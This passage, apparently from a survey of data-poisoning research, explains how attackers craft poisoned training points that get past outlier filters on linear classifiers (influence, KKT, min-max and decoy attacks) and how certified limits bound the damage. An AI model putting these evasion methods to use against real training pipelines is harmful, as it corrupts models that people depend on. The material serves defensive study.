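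At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the resulting attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With at most 5% poison, MNIST-1-7 remained fairly safe: its highest training loss was 0.12. Dogfish behaved similarly. These limits are less reliable than the oracle ones, because a random search can miss the worst shares. The gap between limit and attack is also no longer guaranteed to be small, because a mixture of two attacks that each pass their own refitted filter may not pass the filter refitted to the mixture.

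Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that filters estimated from the data seem more vulnerable than fixed ones. Later experiments by Koh and colleagues suggest that this matters mainly when there is a lot of poison. At 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, their gradient-based attack added 1.1 percentage points of error when it did not account for the filter being refitted to the poisoned data, and 7.5 when it did. The semidefinite program had added 39. At 3% poison or less, accounting for the refitting made their attacks only slightly stronger.

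A filter that keeps retraining gives the attacker more chances to move it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studied a network traffic filter whose sphere is recentred after every new point. The attacker wants the sphere to move until it covers a planned intrusion that now lies outside it. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point on the edge of the current sphere, in the direction of the intrusion.

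How quickly poison can shift the filter's centre depends on whether the filter keeps old data. If it starts with $n$ points and keeps everything, $i$ poisoned points shift the centre by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, so a shift of three radii takes about $19n$ points. If it drops old data to keep up with changes in normal traffic, the shift can grow as $i/n$, and $3n$ points are enough. Dropping the old point nearest to each new one doesn't prevent this steady drift, which in simulations was faster in higher dimensions.

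Those figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a fraction $\nu$ of it and the filter keeps accepting all innocent traffic, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. At 3% of traffic, the limit is about 0.03 radii.

### Models that learn as data arrive

Some models also update continually instead of training once on a finished data set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed a linear classifier that takes one gradient step per example. The defender sets the sphere or slab using clean data that the attacker can't touch. The attacker knows the whole data stream, can insert poisoned points anywhere in it, and wants the model to end up with particular target weights. With the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, each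 example changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1+\exp(y\,\theta_t^\top x)}$$

Every example therefore adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights, so the attacker's success depends on which vectors $yx$ pass the filter. If these include arbitrarily short vectors in the direction of the target, the number of points the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The attacker can't reach the target with any number of points if the vectors all lie on one side of a plane through the origin and the target direction points to the other side.

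Against a sphere filter, the attack is easy whenever the radius exceeds the distance from the origin to either centroid. In the Gaussian example, the centroids are only 1 unit from the origin, so any sphere that keeps a useful amount of clean data allows the attack. The attack is impossible only if both centroids, each multiplied by its label, point away from the target direction and the radius is too small for either sphere to cross the plane.

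A narrow slab can give more protection against an attacker who wants to reverse the model. If $w$ is at most 1 in the same example, the first feature of any point that passes is either zero or has the same sign as the point's label, so no update can lower the weight on that feature. But a slab this narrow keeps at most 68% of the clean data, and the attacker can still add large weights on the other features.

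Between the easy and the impossible cases, the number of poison points an attacker needs varies widely. In one example, the attacker wants to raise a model's single weight from 0.5 to 1. One point is enough if the attacker can choose its size freely. If the filter allows only points of size 10, the attacker needs at least 8, and if it allows only points of size 20, at least 551, because the update shrinks exponentially for points that the model already fits well.

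In experiments on four data sets, Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the model by adding 80 to 200 poisoned points. The slab was the strongest filter they tested. According to their theory, the attack could not succeed even against slabs that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The slab did much better here than the refitted slab did on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, though the attacks differ. One likely reason is that an attacker cannot rotate a slab set from clean data.

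They also considered a weaker attacker who can add poison only at certain positions in the stream and wants to cause errors throughout it. How many errors this attacker can cause depends on how quickly clean data can repair the damage. They constructed two problems, each with a tenth as many poisoned points as clean ones and a filter that limits only the length of $x$. In the problem with one feature, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. The other problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them, so the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. On real data, the error rate was highest for IMDB reviews, even after they had reduced the reviews to 100 features, and lowest for a breast cancer data set with nine.

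Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, go further and limit the long-run loss when an attacker watches the model and adapts. Each arriving example is poisoned with probability $\varepsilon$, and the poison must come from a permitted set $A$, such as a sphere. For any function $V$ of the weights, the attacker's long-run average loss is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\; z \in A}\; \big\{\mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta) + \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big\}$$

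where $z$ is the poisoned point that the attacker has ready, $\theta'$ is the model after the next example and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. Over a long run the changes in $V$ cancel out, so the average loss equals the average of the expression in braces, which cannot exceed its largest value. The researchers choose $V$ from the quadratic functions to make this limit as low as possible.

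They calculate this limit for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. In image classification tests with 1% to 5% poison, the loss from every attack they tried stayed below the limit. The limit also depends on the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, so a defender can use it to choose both. Poor choices left the model open to attack even with the same set of permitted poison.

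## How can poison pass loss and nearest-neighbour filters as well?

Adding more outlier filters to the sphere and slab may give a defender little extra protection. Koh and colleagues designed three attacks to pass all five filters in their study: sphere, slab, loss, nearest-neighbour and subspace. With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error rate of an SVM spam filter from 3% to about 24%, whichever of the five the defender used. All three attacks place the poison in a few tight groups, which gets it past the filters that a few points can influence. They also search for the most harmful positions that the sphere and slab allow.

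### Poison in tight groups

A nearest-neighbour filter deletes isolated points, so an attacker can get poisoned points past it by putting them next to each other. In the Enron spam data, 3% poison is about 124 emails. If these are all copies of two emails, each copy's fifth-nearest neighbour is another copy at distance zero, however strange the email is.

Grouping poisoned points also helps them evade the subspace filter, which learns the main directions of variation from data that include the poison, then measures how far each point lies outside those directions. A large enough group creates a main direction of its own, so its points no longer lie far outside. Grouping helps against the loss filter for a similar reason. Fitting one odd point barely reduces a model's total loss, but fitting 60 that share a location reduces it much more, so training is more likely to fit them and leave each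 with a low loss.

Even plainly mislabelled poison can end up with no loss. Suppose the defender trains an SVM on the earlier Gaussian data, which have 10,000 features and centroids at $e_1$ and $-e_1$. The attacker adds 3% poison to each class, with all the positive poison at $-40e_1$ and all the negative poison at $40e_1$. An SVM trained on clean data puts a weight of about 1.43 on the first feature, which would give each poisoned point a loss of 58 and add 1.75 to the average loss. Training on the poisoned data changes this weight to $-0.025$, which lowers the average loss. The poison then has no loss, and the clean points have a loss of about 1 each. This model gets 84% of test points wrong because it reverses the clean model's predictions.

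Filters refitted to the poisoned data give these scores:

| Filter | Score of the poison | Typical score of a clean point |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 40 | 100 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0 | about 140 |
| Subspace (keeping 95% of the variation) | 0 | about 22 |
| Loss | 0 | about 1 |
| Slab | 15 | 0.5 |

Four of the five filters rate the poison as more normal than the clean data. The loss filter deletes only clean points. The slab filter catches the poison easily, so an attacker who expects that filter has to place the poison more carefully.

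### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common models, an attacker can group the poison in two places without making the attack less harmful. Their Theorem 1 concerns a defender who deletes every point outside a fixed feasible set and then trains a two-class SVM or a logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses the logistic loss. The feasible set for each class must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If $m$ poisoned points can make the defender learn the weights $\hat\theta$, then at most $m$ points at two distinct locations, one per class, can make the defender learn exactly the same weights.

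The proof for the SVM works as follows.

1. The penalty on large weights makes the training objective strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, at the point where all the gradients cancel:
$$\lambda\hat\theta + \sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla\ell(\hat\theta; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla\ell(\hat\theta; x, y) = 0$$
The poison enters this equation only through the sum of its gradients. Any other poison with the same sum produces the same model.
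2. Under the hinge loss, a point with $y\,\hat\theta^\top x$ below 1 has the gradient $-yx$. A point with a product above 1 has no gradient, so the attacker can drop it.
3. Take the remaining poisoned points of one class and replace each with their average. The sum of the gradients stays the same. The average lies in the feasible set because the set is convex, and its product is still below 1.
4. Do the same for the other class, which leaves two locations.

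A point whose product is exactly 1 can contribute any fraction of $-yx$, and the proof handles this by allowing fractional numbers of copies.

Logistic regression needs one more step, because each point's gradient has a different strength, $w = 1/(1+\exp(y\,\hat\theta^\top x))$. The attacker averages the points, weighted by $w$, and then works out how many copies of that average give the same total gradient. Suppose two positive points have $\hat\theta^\top x$ values of 0 and $-2$. Their strengths are 0.50 and 0.88, which sum to 1.38. Their weighted average has a value of $-1.28$ and a strength of 0.78, so 1.77 copies of it replace the two original points. The proof shows that the number of copies never exceeds the number of original points.

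Koh and colleagues state the general result in terms of a set's Carathéodory number, the smallest $n$ such that every point in the set's convex hull is an average of at most $n$ of its points. This number is at most two for a union of two convex sets. The same argument gives $k(k-1)$ locations for an SVM with $k$ classes, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

The sphere, slab, subspace and loss filters all have convex feasible sets. The nearest-neighbour filter doesn't, but copies of a poison point pass it anyway. Assuming that the feasible set stays fixed is less realistic, because a defender refits the filter and merging the poison changes the fit. For the same reason, Steinhardt and colleagues needed four locations when they let the poison move the centroids. According to Koh and colleagues, this change usually favours the attacker when poison points are merged, because concentrated points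 tend to look more normal.

Fractional copies matter little when there are dozens of copies at each location, but they limit what the theorem can prove. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study an attacker who must add a fixed number of points with fixed labels. They note that the theorem does not preserve whole-number counts for each class, so it does not justify searching only two locations in their problem.

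Deleting duplicates doesn't stop such an attack, because a little random noise makes the copies distinct but keeps them close together.

### Searching inside the sphere and slab

The sphere and slab depend on class averages, which 3% poison hardly moves when the clean data cluster well. Grouping therefore does little against them, and the attacker has to treat them as limits on where poison can go. The attacker's problem is

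$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, and the defender adds a penalty on large weights when training. This is a bilevel problem, because each choice of poison requires solving a second optimisation problem to find what the defender would learn. Solving it exactly is intractable in general.

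This version makes three simplifications. It replaces the error rate, which changes in jumps, with the hinge loss. It fixes the filter using only the clean data, although the defender in the experiments always refits it to the clean and poisoned data together. It also assumes that the filter deletes no clean points. Koh and colleagues point out that this third assumption favours the defender, since a cleverer attacker might place poison so that the filter deletes especially useful clean data.

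### The influence attack

The influence attack moves the poisoned points in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the test loss. Biggio and colleagues attacked SVMs in a similar way, but without a filter. The direction for a poisoned point $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$ comes from

$$\nabla_{\tilde x} L = -\,M^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$$

The matrix $M$ describes how the gradient of the point's loss with respect to $\theta$ changes when the point moves slightly. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts the change in gradient into a change in the trained weights. The vector $g_{\text{test}}$ is the average gradient of the test loss, which converts the change in weights into a change in test loss. After each step, the attacker retrains the model and moves any point that has left the feasible set to the nearest position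 inside it.

The hinge loss is made of straight pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula gives poor directions. The attack therefore calculates the gradient with a smoothed hinge loss, while the defender's model still trains on the original hinge loss.

Earlier versions of this attack moved every poisoned point separately. Theorem 1 shows that the attacker needs to move only two, which is much faster and automatically keeps the poison concentrated. Each step still requires a slow calculation with $H^{-1}$, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

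### Choosing the model first

The bilevel problem becomes much easier if the attacker first chooses which model the defender should learn. Koh and colleagues call this model's weights "decoy parameters". A useful decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If its loss on the clean data were high, a small amount of poison could not make the defender learn it.

To find candidates, the attacker takes test points that the clean model fits badly, reverses their labels, adds several copies of them to the clean data and trains a model on the result. The decoy tends to get these test points wrong because it has learned the reversed labels. Its loss on the clean data stays low because reversing the label of a badly fitted point usually makes it easier to fit:

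$$L(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; D_c) \;\le\; L(\theta_c; D_c) + \frac{|D_{\text{flip}}|}{|D_c|}\, L(\theta_c; D_{\text{flip}})$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the clean model and $D_{\text{flip}}$ is the set of relabelled points. If this set is a tenth the size of the clean data and the clean model's average loss on it is 0.5, the decoy's clean loss is at most 0.05 above the minimum. The paper's notes on its experiments give a different rule for selecting points, which picks test points whose reversed label has a high loss. The bound still holds under that rule but is looser.

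The KKT attack then looks for poison that makes the decoy the result of training. Its name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the optimum of a constrained problem. Here they require the poison's gradients to cancel those of the clean data and the penalty at the decoy. For an SVM with a share $\varepsilon_+$ of positive poison at $x_+$ and a share $\varepsilon_-$ of negative poison at $x_-$, the attacker solves

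$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-,\,\varepsilon_+,\,\varepsilon_-} \big\| g - \varepsilon_+ x_+ + \varepsilon_- x_- + \lambda\theta_{\text{decoy}} \big\|_2^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 1 - \theta_{\text{decoy}}^\top x_+ \ge 0, \quad 1 + \theta_{\text{decoy}}^\top x_- \ge 0, \quad \varepsilon_+ + \varepsilon_- = \varepsilon$$

with both points inside the feasible set. The vector $g$ is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, which the attacker calculates once. The two inequalities keep the poison from fitting the decoy so well that it has no gradient. The published program prints $x_+$ in the second inequality, where $x_-$ is meant.

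In the Gaussian example, when the weight on the first feature is $-0.025$, the clean data pull on it with a strength of about 1. To cancel this pull, 3% poison has to lie about 33 units away on the wrong side. A slab filter that keeps 95% of the clean points only accepts poison less than 2 units away in that direction, so the attacker would have to choose a different decoy.

Once the attacker fixes how the poison is split between the two classes, the problem is convex and standard software solves it quickly. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each of 48 decoys on Enron, and used 18 decoys for the IMDB film reviews. Some of the best attacks never reached their decoy, because aiming for a very harmful model and falling short could do more damage than reaching a less harmful one.

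### How a decoy gets poison past the loss filter

The loss filter is hard for an attacker to plan around because it scores points using a model that the poison has helped to train. If the attacker requires each poisoned point to have a low loss under the current model, the points barely change the model. The influence attack doesn't require this. It relies on grouping the poisoned points to lower their loss by the end of training, and Koh and colleagues admit that this depends partly on luck.

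A decoy removes the circularity. The attacker knows roughly what the defender's model will be if the attack succeeds, so the attacker can require a low loss under the decoy and ignore the loss under the current model. In the Gaussian example, the poison has a loss of 58 under the clean SVM, but the filter uses only the loss under the SVM that the defender ends up with, which is 0.

The min-max attack uses this idea to repair the attack that comes with Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate. When poison is scarce, the model may leave the original attack's high-loss points misclassified, and the loss filter then finds them. The improved attack adds one constraint:

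$$\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) \le \tau$$

with $\tau = 0.25$ in the experiments. Each new point now has a high loss under the current weights and a low loss under the decoy, so fitting it tends to move the weights towards the decoy.

A clean point that the defender's model misclassifies has a hinge loss of at least 1. If the poisoned model misclassifies clean points that make up more than 5% of each class's training data, the loss filter uses up its quota on them before it reaches any poison with a loss of 0.25, and so removes clean points that are evidence against the poisoned model.

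The min-max attack sets the label of each new point as it adds it, so it easily handles more than two classes. The influence and KKT attacks need a separate search over how to divide the poison, and that search grows exponentially with the square of the number of classes. On all ten MNIST digits, min-max raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% with the sphere filter in place and to 13.7% with the loss filter.

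### Whole-number word counts

For text, the attacker also has to round fractional word counts to whole numbers. The set of whole-number points isn't convex, so Theorem 1 applies only to the fractional version of the problem. Random rounding moves emails away from their centroid, so Steinhardt and colleagues had to search within a smaller radius.

Koh and colleagues instead work out the expected squared distance before rounding. If a count $x$ becomes one of its two neighbouring whole numbers at random, with $x$ as the average, the expected square is

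$$f(x) = \max_{k \ge 0}\; \big[(2k+1)x - k(k+1)\big]$$

This function joins the squares of successive whole numbers with straight lines. For example, a count of 1.5 has a square of 2.25, but its expected square after rounding is 2.5. Because the function is made of straight pieces, the attacker can express the sphere's limit on the rounded email as linear constraints on the fractional one. The solutions also tend to be close to whole numbers, so rounding changes them less.

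Rounding also scatters the poison, since each copy rounds differently. The attackers therefore generated half or a third as many emails and used each one two or three times. They could not fully control how rounding affected the loss. If a count of 0.01 happens to round up to 1 and the model gives that word a large weight, the email's loss can rise enough for the loss filter to catch it.

### Results on spam and film reviews

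The main experiments used SVMs. The attacker added 3% poison, and the defender fitted the filter to the mixed data, then deleted 5% of each class. Each attack faced the five filters separately, and its score was the lowest test error it achieved against any of them. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB, which has about six times as many training examples as Enron and 17 times as many features.

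| Attack | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | not run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The attacks were timed on the same two processor cores, and the influence attack also used a graphics card. Min-max had no recorded result before 28 minutes because it took that long to process its first decoy, which gave an error of 23.0%.

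Refitting the filter during the influence attack raised the error on Enron to about 21%. With just 1% poison, this version of the attack still raised it to 13%. The attack was much weaker on image data. On Dogfish, 3% poison raised the error from 1% to 8%, and on MNIST-1-7 the attack had no appreciable effect, which fits the low limits that Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated for a sphere and slab.

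Koh and colleagues also worked out what each filter contributed. The sphere was essential, because without it an attacker could put poison arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab reduced the attack's effect on error by a few percentage points on every data set. It mattered most on the image data sets, where 1% poison without the slab raised the error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. The loss filter took a few points off the error from the influence attack on Enron, mostly because of unlucky rounding. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added almost no protection.

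Attacks designed without these filters in mind did much worse. When the researchers ran the influence attack without grouping, the smoothed loss or the rounding correction, the loss and subspace filters kept the error on Enron to 11% or less. Min-max without a decoy reached only 10.0% error against the loss filter, even with the improved rounding. An attack that could only reverse labels added about 2 percentage points to the error, even though it faced only the sphere filter and could use relabelled copies of the test emails. A defender who had tested only against attacks like these would have had good reason to trust the filters.

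The experiments didn't test a defender who applies several filters at once. Since the attacks are designed to pass all five filters, combining filters might not help much, and each extra one would delete more clean data.

### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker in these experiments knows the test set, which makes the attacks stronger, but they still work without it. When Koh and colleagues optimised the attacks on the clean training data instead, the error on Enron fell from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack, from 22.5% to 16.5% for the KKT attack and from 23.7% to 19.0% for min-max. The influence attack weakened the most, probably because it optimises directly for the test points, while the other two use them mainly to build decoys.

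The attacks depend more heavily on guessing correctly how the defender trains. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of training to the exact minimum. In another, the defender used the logistic loss while the attacker planned for the hinge loss. All three attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage in both tests. A decoy helps poison pass the loss filter only if the defender's model ends up close to it, so a different training method can leave the poison with a high loss.

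This gives the defender some protection, but relying on it would be risky because it would in effect mean counting on the training method staying secret. Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers can allow for the uncertainty by requiring a lower loss under the decoy, though they did not test such an attack against the changed defenders.

### Does stronger regularisation help?

Increasing regularisation, the penalty on large weights, generally raised the error on Enron behind the sphere filter, even though the penalty limits how far any one point can move a model. The researchers fixed the poison and varied the defender's penalty from a tenth of the value the attacker expected to ten times that value. At the weakest penalty, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, but min-max still caused 22%.

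The sphere filter's scores don't depend on the model, so the same poison got through each time and only the training differed. Koh and colleagues explain that a model with a strong penalty has less freedom to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it makes more mistakes on the clean data. This also suggests that the attacks don't exploit overfitting, since a stronger penalty would then have weakened them.

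Results were more mixed with the loss filter. A stronger penalty changed the model enough to expose some of the poison from the influence and KKT attacks. The min-max attack at first became more harmful as the penalty increased, possibly because its fixed loss limit was stricter than the KKT attack's and left a larger margin for error.

Koh and colleagues contrast these results with a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues, which found that weaker regularisation made image classifiers easier to poison. Those experiments used no filter and few training images, about 500 for telling two digits apart. Models are more likely to overfit in that setting, so both findings may be right.

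Koh and colleagues chose the penalty using clean data, whereas a real defender would choose it using poisoned data. According to Costa and colleagues, a 2021 study of logistic regression by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the penalty adjust during the attack and found that it grew as the attacker added poison. The larger penalty partly stabilised the model but also pushed its weights towards zero.

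### What a person would notice

This poison doesn't have to look right to a human reader, and the attacker can choose any labels for it. Someone who read the 124 poisoned emails might well reject them, especially because many would be nearly identical. The attacks therefore matter most when there is too much data for anyone to read.

The grouping could also expose the poison, since a filter that looked for suspiciously dense clusters instead of isolated points might find these particular attacks. Koh and colleagues expect that more sophisticated filters could defeat the attacks, but they also expect attackers to adapt again, so they prefer training methods with proven guarantees.

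### How close these attacks come to the worst case

The errors on Enron and IMDB show how much damage an attacker can do, but a better attack could do more. The attack picks decoys using a rule of thumb that doesn't account for the filters, so it may miss achievable decoys that are more harmful.

Later work supports the view that the choice of decoy, or target model, matters more than the method for reaching it. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) presents an attack that adds poisoned points one at a time until the defender's model is close enough to a chosen target. The KKT attack requires the number of points to be set in advance and has to start again if that number changes. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used both methods to cause errors on one subgroup of the data, and the KKT attack never produced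 the smallest effective set of poison. The newer method also gives a lower limit on how many points any attack would need to reach a given target, and it usually came close to that limit. Bigger improvements are therefore likelier to come from considering more targets than from refining the method.

Finding the most damaging attack is hard even without a filter. Costa and colleagues rewrote the bilevel problem for logistic regression in a form that a general-purpose solver can solve exactly, at least in principle. They tested it on eight data sets with fewer than 60 features each, requiring only that each feature of the poison stay within its range in the clean data. A quick local search found damaging attacks on most of the data sets. On Spambase, another collection of emails, 5% poison cut the classifier's accuracy by 26 percentage points. With the new formulation, the solver found much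 tighter upper limits on the damage within an hour, but it was still hard to prove that an attack was the most damaging possible.

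## Which datasets and models resist indiscriminate poison?

The same attack can ruin a model trained on one dataset and barely affect a model trained on another. Koh and colleagues' influence attack worked on Enron but not on MNIST-1-7. To explain the difference, they conjectured that poison does the most damage when the data have many features and the classes lie close together.

Dimension can't fully explain why some datasets resist poisoning better than others. Dogfish and Enron have similar numbers of features per training example (about 1.1 and 1.2), yet Enron is much easier to poison.

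Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a better explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They attacked linear classifiers without a filter, using the influence, KKT and min-max attacks and the later model-targeted attack. The four attacks usually did about equally well on the same data set, but with 3% poison the rise in an SVM's error ranged from 2.4 percentage points on one data set to 33 on another. This suggests that the data matter more than the choice of attack. The researchers also looked for an upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

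### Separation, spread and room for poison

Their explanation uses three quantities, all measured along the weights $\theta_c$ of the model trained on clean data, so each data point $x$ is reduced to a single number, $\theta_c^\top x$.

$$\text{Sep} = |\theta_c^\top\mu_+ - \theta_c^\top\mu_-|$$

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{p_+\text{Var}_+(\theta_c^\top x) + p_-\text{Var}_-(\theta_c^\top x)}$$

$$\text{Size} = \max_{(x,y)\in F}\theta_c^\top x \;-\; \min_{(x,y)\in F}\theta_c^\top x$$

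Sep (projected separability) is the distance between the two class averages, and SD is the typical spread within a class. The shares of the data in each class are $p_+$ and $p_-$. Size (projected constraint size) is the length of the range the poison may occupy. Without a filter, only the data format limits the feasible set $F$, for example through the range of a pixel. Doubling the weights doubles all three quantities without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare data sets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

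For the hinge loss, their theorem limits the error rate after the best possible attack:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; L_c(\theta_c) + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{Size})$$

As in Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate, the poisoned model's error rate can't exceed its total training loss. That total is at most the clean model's loss on the same mixture, and the clean model's loss on any permitted point is at most $1 + \text{Size}$ if its boundary passes through the feasible set.

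The first term is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and the second is small when the feasible set is small. The limit is looser than the earlier certificate's because it uses the clean model's weights instead of searching for the weights that give the lowest limit. In the earlier Gaussian example, with a slab that keeps 95% of clean points, Size is about 8.5 and the theorem gives a limit of 0.66, compared with 0.45 from the certificate.

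### An exact answer for one feature

Suya and colleagues work out the best attack exactly for data with a single feature. They assume that the classes are bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred at $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, and that the poison can lie anywhere from $-u$ to $u$. To keep the problem tractable, they restrict the model's weight to 1 or $-1$, but the model can also shift its boundary. The best attack places poison at only two points, with positive labels at $-u$ and negative labels at $u$.

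The attack either reverses the model or merely shifts its boundary. It can reverse the model when

$$\varepsilon(1+u) \;\ge\; f(1+\gamma) - f(1-\gamma), \qquad f(t) = t\,\Phi(t/\sigma) + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the poison's loss under the correct model, and the right side is the extra loss on clean data from reversing that model.

With $\gamma = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and 3% poison, the right side is 1.61, so the attacker needs $u$ to be at least about 53. At that distance the error jumps to 84%. At any shorter distance the attacker can only shift the boundary, which raises the error from 15.87% to 15.93%. If the classes are centred at $-3$ and 3 instead, the poison has to be about 132 units out.

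An ordinary SVM is easier to reverse because its weight can shrink towards zero. In the same one-feature problem with no penalty on the weight, it reverses when $\varepsilon u$ exceeds $\gamma$, because the poison then contributes a larger gradient than the clean data when the weight is near zero. Sep/Size is $\gamma/u$ here, so this happens when Sep/Size falls below the poison fraction $\varepsilon$.

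### How well the measurements predict damage

Suya and colleagues measured both ratios for seven data sets. In Adult, the model uses census records to predict whether a person has a high income. The researchers made Filtered Enron by deleting the 3% of emails nearest the clean model's boundary. The table gives their results for an SVM with 3% poison and no filter.

| Data set | Error before attack | Rise in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
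|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios separate the resistant data sets from the vulnerable ones, but the error before the attack doesn't. For example, Adult is hard to classify and hard to poison, while Filtered Enron is classified almost perfectly and is the easiest to poison. The IMDB film reviews also have low ratios, at 2.57 and 0.002. The researchers took the damage figure for IMDB from Koh and colleagues.

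The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The ratios use only test points that the clean model classifies correctly. When all test points are included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. That lower value fits Adult's final error better than the rise in its error. The figures for Dogfish are also uncertain because the attacks overfitted to test images that the attacker knew. In one comparison, the error reached 31.8% on those images but only 6.5% on the training images. Suya and colleagues present the link as a correlation, though they also found that changing one factor at a time on MNIST-1-7 gradually changed its vulnerability.

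The measurements help explain what a filter achieves. Using sphere and slab filters together raised Enron's Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at 1.18. The attack still added 25.6 points of error, compared with 31.9 without them. With the same filters, Dogfish had almost the same Sep/Size, 0.12, but the attack added only 4.3 points. So a filter that leaves less room for poison can't make up for poorly separated classes. Sep/Size also doesn't measure sideways displacement.

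Better features can improve separation. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The features came from neural networks of different quality, and the poison had to stay within the range of clean values for each feature. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the poison did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was $-0.98$. This protection depends on having a poison-free network to supply the features.

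### Some models need a minimum amount of poison

An attacker who wants the defender to learn one particular model may need a minimum amount of poison, however extreme each point is. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) calculate this minimum in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They call a set of weights reachable if some poison makes the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel at those weights, which the KKT attack also tries to achieve.

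Let $g_c(\theta)$ be the average gradient of the clean data's loss at the target weights. If the gradients cancel, so do their components along $\theta$:

$$\theta^\top g_c(\theta) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\text{average}_{\text{poison}}\big[\theta^\top\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)\big] = 0$$

When the first term is positive, the clean data pull the weights towards zero, so the poison has to make the second term negative. Under the logistic loss, a poisoned point with $t = y\,\theta^\top x$ contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$, which is never less than about $-0.278$. A point far on the correct side of the boundary already fits and exerts almost no pull, while a point on the wrong side pulls the weights the wrong way. The attacker therefore needs a poison fraction of at least

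$$\tau = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\theta^\top g_c(\theta)}{0.278}\right)$$

No poison can produce the target below $\tau$, but some poison can at or above it if the attacker may place the poison anywhere. A filter can only make the target harder to reach. The same argument works for an SVM without a weight penalty, with 1 in place of 0.278.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three training points on a line. The points at $-1$ and 1 have positive labels, and the point at 0 has a negative label. Logistic regression trained on these points predicts a positive label with odds of 2 to 1 at every position, which means a constant term of $\ln 2$. To double this term to $2\ln 2$, the attacker needs poison equal to about two-thirds of the clean data, or two points. Adding two positive points at 0 is enough, because it changes the odds to 4 to 1.

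The doubled model makes the same predictions as the original, only more confidently. The theory is limited because $\tau$ measures how hard it is to induce particular weights, not how hard it is to cause errors. In the earlier Gaussian example, reversing the clean SVM's weight from 1.43 to $-1.43$ would take 1.5 times as much poison as clean data. A weight of $-0.025$ makes the same wrong predictions and takes only 2.5% as much poison as clean data, so an attacker who only wants errors would aim for the smaller weight.

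Experiments on all ten MNIST digits show the same effect. Lu and colleagues refined the KKT attack into Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the poison in small steps until the gradients nearly cancel at the target. Their target for logistic regression had $\tau = 1.15$. With only 3% poison, the attack could not reach this target, but it still cut accuracy by 23 percentage points. When they halved the target's weights, the same amount of poison cut accuracy by 44 points.

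### Do indiscriminate attacks work on neural networks?

The earlier upper limits and the proof that two locations are enough don't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex. Training can end at many sets of weights, depending on the initial weights and the order of the data, so the result is harder to predict for an attacker who supplies the poison in advance.

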